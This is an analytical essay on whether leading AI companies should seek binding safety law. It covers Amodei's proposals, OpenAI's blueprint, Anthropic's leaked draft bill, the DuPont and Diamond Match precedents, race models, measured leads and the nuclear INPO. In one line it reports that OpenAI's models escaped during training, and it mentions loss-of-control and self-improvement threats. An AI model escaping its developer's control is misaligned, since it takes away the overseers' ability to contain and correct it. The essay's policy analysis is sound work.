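A rival has no commercial reason to match a six-month pause by the leader. People who favour binding law think the same is true of any expensive precaution. They expect at least one company to refuse, and a voluntary body cannot force that company to comply, so they want the leader to ask the government for a rule that binds every company from the same day. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei made this argument about AI in November 2026. He wrote that even if Anthropic and most other frontier companies operated safely, the public could be endangered if one company did not.

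### Removing the fear of being undercut

In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, only a penalty of more than $6 million a year made the follower keep the standard. Suppose inspectors catch a careless company one year in four. A $20 million fine would then cost it $5 million a year on average, which is too little to make it comply, while a $30 million fine would cost it $7.5 million, which is enough. With the larger fine, the leader no longer needs to be 80 percent sure of the follower's intentions, but it needs to trust the inspectors.

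The value of such a law depends on what the companies were doing before it. The table shows the change in yearly earnings, in millions of dollars, once both companies obey.

| Before the law | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut corners | +4 | 0 |
| Only the leader is careful | +12 | −6 |

A leader that is already careful gains three times as much from a binding law as one that cuts corners, because it has already paid to meet the standard and wins back the customers it lost. Acting alone first therefore gives a leader a stronger reason to ask for a law, but it also gives the follower a reason to lobby against one.

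Even a company that cuts corners can sincerely want a law against doing so. In the first example of two equal companies, both cut corners, but both would have earned more if something had stopped them.

Like lawsuits, fines come too late to prevent a catastrophe, so some proposals for AI would let the government block the release of a dangerous model.

### From transparency to a speed limit

Amodei did not ask for that power at first. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or escape human control. It could not yet tell what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created useless paperwork and missed the worst risks, which is the option-value argument for waiting, applied to a law. Anthropic instead supported transparency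 laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

By June he thought the dangers were clear enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much frontier models threatened computer security. He compared AI to cars, drugs and aircraft, and proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs in the United States. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

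In aviation, the law removes the fear of being undercut, since no manufacturer can sell a cheaper airliner by skipping certification. But a regulator can also come to depend on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. One of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In November Amodei went further and proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI:

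- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
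- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have roughly the access of an employee to each company's safety practices.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One method is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

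The June plan focused on release, but OpenAI's models had escaped during training. The extension to training and internal use closes that gap.

A leader that already tests its models and hosts evaluators would lose little under the first three principles. It could lose more under the other two. A 90-day wait after each new model would delay the leader and its follower equally, so a six-month lead would stay the same. But if the wait applied only to models more capable than anything else in the industry, only the leader would have to wait. A capability threshold also stops the first company to reach it. If it held the leader back for four months while the follower kept working below it, a six-month lead would shrink to two months.

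The law would also require more of Anthropic than it does now. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, but Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post that cites Reuters. This is some evidence against the suspicion that he only wants to make rivals copy Anthropic.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who could use an American slowdown to catch up. To prevent this, Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and protecting the secrets of American models. How much a federal speed limit would hurt the leader depends partly on how well those controls work.

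### Who decides on a release

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree about who should control the pace of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported that Anthropic proposed that the leading companies work out a way to pause together, while OpenAI wanted governments to decide. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, and that no single lab, company or interest group should set the pace.

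OpenAI proposes a federal law based on the requirements that state laws share. Large developers would have to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety plans, report incidents and pay for an independent audit each year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, would eventually evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

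CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The blueprint emphasizes democratic government but leaves the most important decision, whether to release a model, with the company. OpenAI argues that a new institution needs staff, computers and credibility before it takes on more duties. The blueprint would make developers publish CAISI's findings and their own response, and bad publicity might deter some of them. But a follower could still legally release a model that CAISI considered dangerous, so a careful leader would have to worry about being undercut.

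In a later article on AI policy, OpenAI argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier companies now largely write their own rules. It added that a federal law should not entrench the current leaders. Whether a law does so depends on its wording, which both companies have tried to influence.

### When the leader writes the law

Many critics of self-regulation also want a law. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called for legislation in Congress and safeguards beyond self-regulation, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and British deputy prime minister, has said that AI companies cannot keep marking their own homework. But he also called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't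 keep marking their own homework*. A law can set the wrong test just as an industry standard can, and legislators usually take longer to correct it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation at all. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Anthropic already ran the tests that Amodei wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf also points out that supervisors inside banks have influence because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to either seek better-paid jobs at the companies they examine or lack the skill to challenge them. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

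Karpf was writing in September about Amodei's first essay on pacing. The November principles address part of his criticism, because they would require evaluators and give the government power to stop a model. They do not address his main objection, that a market leader with good intentions still has a conflict of interest when it helps write the law.

The best evidence for that objection came from Anthropic. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or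 a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Under Anthropic's draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

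The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because it overrides many of the same state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that that bill's June draft overrode them for three years, and that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

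Hashim concedes that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security. There is also a legitimate reason to involve a court, since an administration that can block dangerous models could use that power against a developer it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. A court can protect against that kind of misuse even with a lower threshold for action.

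After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, admitting that its wording was "not precise enough". Amodei's November essay called for a federal law that would set a minimum and let states go further. The main proposals differ most in whether the government could stop a model.

| Proposal in 2026 | Who would test models | Could the government stop one? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | A government agency or private organisations it authorises | Yes |
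| OpenAI, June | CAISI, with certified outside assessors | No |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only through a federal court |
| Amodei, November | Government agencies or organisations they license | Yes, even during training |

The leaked draft would have protected every frontier developer, including Anthropic, from stricter state laws and from a government that wanted to act quickly. This differs from the kind of regulatory capture people usually describe, in which a leader raises its rivals' costs. Legislators can look for both kinds by asking which clauses would ever delay the leader's own next model. The November principles contain several such clauses, but they are an outline, and the October draft was the closest thing to a law that Anthropic had put in front of Congress.

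### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, was the largest maker, with about half of American production and a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which filters out harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but for the next twelve years it argued that the evidence was too weak to justify wider limits.

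The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but European companies could continue making them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency considered restricting other uses in 1980, DuPont and its customers formed an alliance to oppose this. DuPont had spent several years looking for substitutes and had found some promising ones, but it largely stopped the work in the early 1980s, after Ronald Reagan's election made new limits unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would have paid for them while CFCs remained legal.

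In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs. It estimated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. By then British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council had given the Environmental Protection Agency a deadline to decide on new American rules. A purely American rule would again have left DuPont's European rivals free to sell CFCs, whereas a treaty would bind them too. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s and to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

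DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On March 15 a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over much of the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont announced nine days later that it would phase out CFCs.

People still dispute whether DuPont acted on the science or for commercial advantage. The case for a commercial motive is that CFCs had become a cheap commodity and brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales. A ban would force customers to buy more expensive substitutes, and a company with DuPont's research staff could expect to win much of that business. Limits would also raise the price of the CFCs it could still sell. Congress anticipated this and taxed CFCs from 1990, which took back part of the producers' gain. Legislators could do the same whenever a safety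 law enriches the market leader that asked for it.

However, DuPont had no finished substitute for most uses in 1986, and its research had been nearly idle for five years. Its British rival ICI brought the main new refrigerant to market at about the same time. If DuPont had secretly been ahead on substitutes, it would have had little reason to reject a phase-out in early March 1988 and then accept one three weeks later.

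The dates suggest that DuPont accepted a phase-out when it did because of the NASA panel's findings, and that it could afford to because of its commercial position. They also suggest that it supported a treaty in 1986 in good part because it feared an American rule that would not bind its rivals.

### Diamond and the poisonous match

Around 1900 most American matches contained white phosphorus. Its fumes gave factory workers "phossy jaw", a disease that rotted the jawbone and could kill. French chemists had patented a safe substitute in 1898, and the Diamond Match Company, the largest American producer, bought the US rights but kept making poisonous matches for about ten years. The safe ones cost slightly more, so any company that switched alone could expect its rivals to undercut it.

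Several European countries agreed in 1906 to ban white phosphorus matches. In 1910 a US government study documented more than a hundred cases of the disease in American factories, and reformers proposed a federal tax high enough to end production. They chose a tax because Congress doubted that the Constitution allowed it to ban the matches outright. Smaller manufacturers objected that the tax would make them dependent on Diamond, which owned the patent on the substitute.

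Diamond first offered to license the patent. In January 1911, after public pressure and an appeal from President William Howard Taft, it gave up the patent so that anyone could use the formula. In April 1912, Congress passed the tax on white phosphorus matches, which took effect in July 1913 at two cents per hundred, and banned their import. The matches soon disappeared from American shops.

Diamond's decision answered the capture objection because the company no longer controlled what the law would force its rivals to use. A promise of fair treatment would have required those rivals to trust it. SawStop, by contrast, offered its saw-brake patent only if a safety rule took effect. Diamond's sacrifice was smaller than it may appear, because the patent had only a few years left to run and the company kept its factories, brands and position as the largest producer.

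### When a leader stops waiting

DuPont waited twelve years after the first scientific warning, and Diamond waited about ten years after it acquired the safe formula. Both changed position when the government was already preparing to act. Their support mattered because it removed an obstacle in each case. DuPont had been the most powerful opponent of limits, and Diamond's patent had made the match tax look like a gift to a monopoly. A leader probably has the most influence over a law when legislators are likely to pass one but have not settled its terms.

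By then, Diamond had a working substitute that it could give away immediately, while DuPont had a list of candidate substitutes and needed the law to create customers for them. A market leader can therefore support a law without having a finished solution, if the law allows time to develop one.

The best time to adopt a safety standard is earlier for the public than for the market leader. CFCs can stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so the gas DuPont sold while it waited went on destroying ozone long after the company changed its mind. Match workers developed phossy jaw during the years when Diamond owned a safe formula and nobody had to use it.

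AI companies also began asking for stronger laws when legislation looked more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI published its blueprint the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Amodei published the five principles after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. But he had already given his reasons for moving beyond transparency in his June essay, so the election cannot explain the whole change.

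A market leader that asks for a law may not get one soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that President Trump would veto any AI regulation that Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate with Democrats. Until a law passes, a market leader that wants one has to choose between slowing down alone and racing.

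Anthropic has begun to follow some of its own proposals. It has adopted the 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November to at least January to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh, and notes that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

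## How much of its lead a company can spend on safety

A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead if rivals keep working at the same pace. Whether a market leader can accept such a delay depends on the length of its lead and on what it loses as the lead shrinks. Researchers have modelled that loss for more than a decade, mostly without data. Measurements of the leads themselves are more recent, and they are rough.

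### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

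A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

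With *n* teams, the level of safety in equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

- If they know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*).
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* ÷ (*e* × (*n* − 1) + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader wins with *s* = *Δ* ÷ *e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

Any result above 1 means complete safety.

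In an example with *e* at 1 and *μ* at 1.5, team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9. If neither knows anything, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and A wins with a 25 percent chance of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.6 and wins with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, A can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because otherwise B could win by taking almost no precautions. This leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

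When everything is known, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety. If enmity were only 0.5, A could spend twice its lead, because B would rather let a fairly careful rival win than take the extra risk needed to beat it.

The table gives the average chance of disaster, in percent, over all the capabilities the teams might have, with *μ* still at 1.5.

| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
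|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25 | 50 | 52 |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 50 | 63 | 63 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 33 | 30 |

A third team raises the risk partly because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. Enmity between teams raises it because they will accept more danger to avoid losing. Knowing rivals' positions can raise or lower the risk, since a team that learns it is far ahead can be more careful, but one that learns it is barely ahead has to take less care to stay there. At full enmity, this knowledge raises the risk overall, while at an enmity of 0.5 it lowers the risk slightly.

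Extra teams generally raise the risk, but they can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied races for military technology and viewed openness more favourably. In their model, rivals that know each other's capabilities usually run less risk than rivals that know only their own. The exception is when a small performance advantage makes winning much more likely.

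Armstrong and colleagues derive the safety levels, but they assume that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. Nobody knows how many months of its lead a real company must give up to halve the chance of a disaster. They also assume that a company that finishes second gains nothing except the benefit of seeing someone else succeed, whereas several AI companies can sell similar models at the same time.

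### Followers that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which the lead can change. Two rival states gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the version it has. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely, but its rival may win first.

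In one example, a state faces an 11 percent chance of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a 1 percent chance if it deploys the version one step below. The leader's older technology is the best a follower can build, so the follower has to take the 11 percent risk to deploy it. If the follower catches up with the leader, it can deploy that technology at a 1 percent risk.

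If the follower is far behind or does not much mind losing, it waits. The leader can then wait too, or deploy only the safer version, and the danger rises if the follower catches up. A hostile follower with a fair chance of winning is more dangerous, because it gambles on technology it barely understands. The leader may then take greater risks itself to win before the follower causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls when the follower catches up.

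A leader with a long lead could therefore make matters worse by giving up only part of it, because a follower that had been too far behind to compete might come close enough to take risks with safety. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers weak support, since players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can tempt rivals to use more of it. In one example, two states with low enmity both hold back their most powerful version if the chance of disaster is above about 20 percent, but deploy it at every stage if the chance is below about 17 percent. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements eventually reduce the danger, so this is a reason to keep improving safety rather than stop partway.

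### Would rivals keep a promise to slow down?

Three models from 2026 examine voluntary restraint among AI developers, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies choosing when to release a product that improves the longer they work on it. In the main example, the first to release takes 70 percent of the market. Fear of coming second makes both companies release at only 32 percent of maximum quality. If they can make binding promises to wait, they release at 91 percent and both earn more. When one company develops faster, it releases first, so having a lead does not by itself make a company wait.

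The promises work only if others can see when a company breaks its word and can punish it. Qi assumes the punishment without explaining who would impose it. Qi also assumes that a better model does less harm, which is reasonable for faults that more testing removes but a poor assumption for dangers that grow with a model's ability, such as hacking.

A fixed waiting period can backfire in this model. If companies have to stop improving a product while it waits for approval, they submit it earlier to keep their place in the queue, and the public gets a worse product on the same day. Letting companies keep improving the product during the wait removes the problem.

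In a second version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep new AI models hidden until release. If safety research advances at half the companies' top speed and models stay hidden for four months, a company that breaks its promise gains a two-month lead before anyone notices. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. Outside evaluators who see models before release can shorten that period.

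This appears to contradict the finding that knowledge of rivals can make a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to a rival's cheating by racing. AI companies can change their plans every month, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits them better, provided someone is monitoring them for cheating.

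Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three equal companies. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. When they race, each uses 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule that would suit the three companies best, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 6 percent.

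If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a rule for everyone would bring. By Gan's formulas, the company following the rule would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the main commercial prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent. A voluntary promise by all three would also fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

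The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also had to assume how fast the companies race, and then chose a value for arriving early that would produce that speed, so the model can't show that real companies race because of the prize. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The models also disagree about where the danger comes from.

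| | Whose choices create the danger | Can rivals respond during the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | No |
| Stafford and colleagues | Those of any state that deploys | Yes |
| Qi | Those of each company that releases | Yes, until they release |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The most capable company's | Yes, at once or after a lag |
| Gan | Every company's, in equal parts | No, each chooses one speed |

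If every company adds to the danger, a leader can remove only its own part by stopping. But that benefit lasts even after a rival overtakes the leader, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it does not.

### How long the leads are

Outsiders cannot measure exactly how far one closed developer is ahead of another, because companies do not show them every new model. Release dates give a rough idea. Qi notes that OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released frontier models between November 12 and 24, 2025. But companies may time their releases to match a rival's, so these models may not have been ready at the same time. A year after those releases, Amodei thought the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

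Open-weight models are easier to compare with closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* takes an open-weight model, finds the first closed model with the same score on a general index of ability, and counts the months between their releases. In mid-2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier.

The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026, having put it at three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

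Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, point out that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the real gap is probably larger than four months. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that an average score can hide a big difference on a single test, so a leader worried about hacking should look at the gap in hacking ability. On Epoch AI's figures, a company that found its model dangerously good at hacking would have about half a year before anyone could download an equally capable one.

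A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a leader's model can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as its follower's if the lead is three months, and 2.8 times as long if it is six. If the leader's model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, the model of a follower six months behind can complete tasks that take about six.

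### The price of three months

A six-month lead means the follower is where the leader was six months ago, but the follower may need more than six months to catch up even if the leader stops. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain to be picked up as the gap closes. Companies in the same country can probably catch up with each other faster, because they can buy the same chips and hire each other's staff.

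Suppose a leader stops improving its models for three months while its rivals carry on. The table shows the effect under four sets of assumptions. In the second row, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, and the follower closes the gap at an even pace. In the last row, there are two equal rivals.

| | Leader three months ahead | Leader six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead left if catching up takes as long as the lead | None | 3 months |
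| Lead left if catching up takes twice as long | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Market share, if the first to release takes 70 percent (Qi) | Falls from 70 to 50 percent | Stays at 70 percent |
| Chance of winning the main prize (Gan) | Falls from 39 to 33 percent | Falls from 44 to 39 percent |

In Qi's market, the leader loses nothing until its rival draws level, and then it loses 20 percentage points at once. A company six months ahead could therefore spend three of those months on safety without losing anything. In Gan's market, arriving early helps but doesn't decide the result, so a three-month delay loses the leader about five percentage points whether its lead is long or short, although a long lead does make the company richer. No one has measured which description fits AI better. If customers can easily switch to a newer model, the loss is likely to be gradual.

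Safety work reduces a company's technical lead mainly when it stops research on more capable models. If a company postpones a release by three months but continues its research, it loses three months of sales of the new product but keeps most of its technical lead. Tests run while engineers finish other work may cause no delay. A leader can therefore do much more safety work than the length of its lead suggests, as long as most of that work doesn't delay the next model.

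The benefit of a pause depends on what the company does with the time. By Gan's formulas, three months of ordinary safety research would cut the later danger from the company's own models by about 23 percent. Moving all its research computing to safety would cut it by about 43 percent. Both figures leave out the risk from models already in use during the pause. They also depend on a rate of learning that Gan derived from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they are no more reliable than that judgment. Companies might also use some of the extra safety to go faster. When Gan assumes that safety research is more productive for everyone, racing companies speed up and lose between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

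### Pausing alone

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. They were worried about AI systems that can design their own successors. But they thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped.

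The hardest part of a joint pause is checking that others have stopped. Anthropic notes that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment that has many other purposes. The reward for cheating is also very large, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Countries have verified arms agreements before, including the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but they took decades to build the methods and trust. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mainly change which company was in front.

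Quartz reported that Clark told CNN the industry was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake. That same week, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. It therefore had a strong financial reason not to stop alone, and it had already dropped its promise to do so. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

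Some critics wanted Anthropic to pause development for about three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders check that it was doing so, and invite its rivals to join. They thought slower developers could not catch up in that time and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would face heavy pressure to follow. Governments had paid attention when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, so they might respond to a pause as well.

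These critics also questioned whether it matters if a careful company leads. If capable AI can solve the safety problem, they argued, another leader would use it for that too, since no company wants to lose control of its own models. If the problem is too hard, the careful company will fail too. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where a few more months of work or a stricter test would make the difference. A careful leader and a pause would both help most in those cases.

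Others replied that a company can send this signal only once. Anthropic had held back Mythos because of specific hacking abilities, and software makers could use the time to fix the flaws the model found. A pause over a more general fear might achieve little, and rivals would then be less likely to take the next pause seriously. On this view, a unilateral pause would work better later, once more researchers at other companies shared the concern.

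Anthropic's prediction that a new company would take the lead is right only if the pause lasts longer than rivals need to catch up. A company six months ahead could pause for three and still lead. The top American companies are a few months apart at most, so any of them would probably lose first place by pausing for half a year, but might keep it after a pause of a few weeks. Whether a leader would stay ahead through the critics' three-month pause depends on the exact size of its lead, which outsiders cannot see.

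The models support Anthropic's view that restraint by one company achieves much less than restraint by all, but they show that it still lowers the risk. Gan estimates a fall from 75 to 57 percent, which would benefit the public enormously if the numbers were right. A careful company would achieve most of that reduction by weakening its own position, so shareholders would object, though the public might still want the company to do it. A less drastic slowdown, cutting research from 50 to 10 percent of the company's computing power, would lower the risk to 68 percent and the company's chance of the main prize from 33 to about 19 percent.

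Anthropic also wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This commitment is conditional and loosely worded. If every leading company makes one like it, each can wait for the others and nobody stops. Anthropic acknowledged that to pause together, companies would need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need evaluators inside every company that could take the lead, including those in China, because a single unmonitored developer could keep going.

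## Joint safety bodies that worked: nuclear power, airlines and car brakes

Since the early 1980s, American nuclear operators have funded an organisation that inspects and grades all their plants. Airlines have also worked with each other on safety, as have carmakers. There is evidence that safety improved in all three industries, but regulators were adding rules and technology was getting better at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the joint efforts contributed.

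### Nuclear power

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, the utilities that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). William Lee, one of its main founders, was president of Duke Power, which designed and built its own plants and was among the most capable operators. Lee later said the accident had taught utilities that obeying regulations did not necessarily make them safe, and that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us", according to NEI Insight (1999), an industry newsletter. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so none could free ride by staying out.

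INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks on site, watching the plant operate and reviewing its data, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The team reports strengths and weaknesses, and the plant's managers reply in writing with plans to fix the problems. INPO expects more than the legal minimum enforced by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 review by Congress's auditors. Between visits, INPO now also tracks data from every plant, and utilities can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, an INPO executive said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

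INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO pointed out, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. It grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and shares the grades privately with the heads of all the utilities. Chief executives have to attend a meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

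The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets utilities' premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The article adds that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular problems.

In the newsletter post *Why is INPO far more effective*, Devanney gives insurance most of the credit. The Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a major accident at any one of them, and Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But in 1979 the act capped each owner's share at $5 million per reactor for each accident. Congress raised the cap to $63 million in 1988, nine years after the utilities founded INPO. Fear that the government would close plants after another accident probably mattered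 more than insurance at the start.

The shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's operation for years, but this had little effect on its owner, Philadelphia Electric, until the plant was shut and losing money every day. The NRC ordered the closure in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then reviewed the company's recovery plans and told its leaders that the plans were inadequate. It went further than the NRC's order by blaming senior management as well as the operators. The company's president and chairman both left in 1988, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

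In *Hostages of Each Other*, a detailed study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, Rees considers self-regulation a surprising success and attributes much of INPO's power to the regulator behind it. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, similarly called INPO a complement to government, not a substitute for it.

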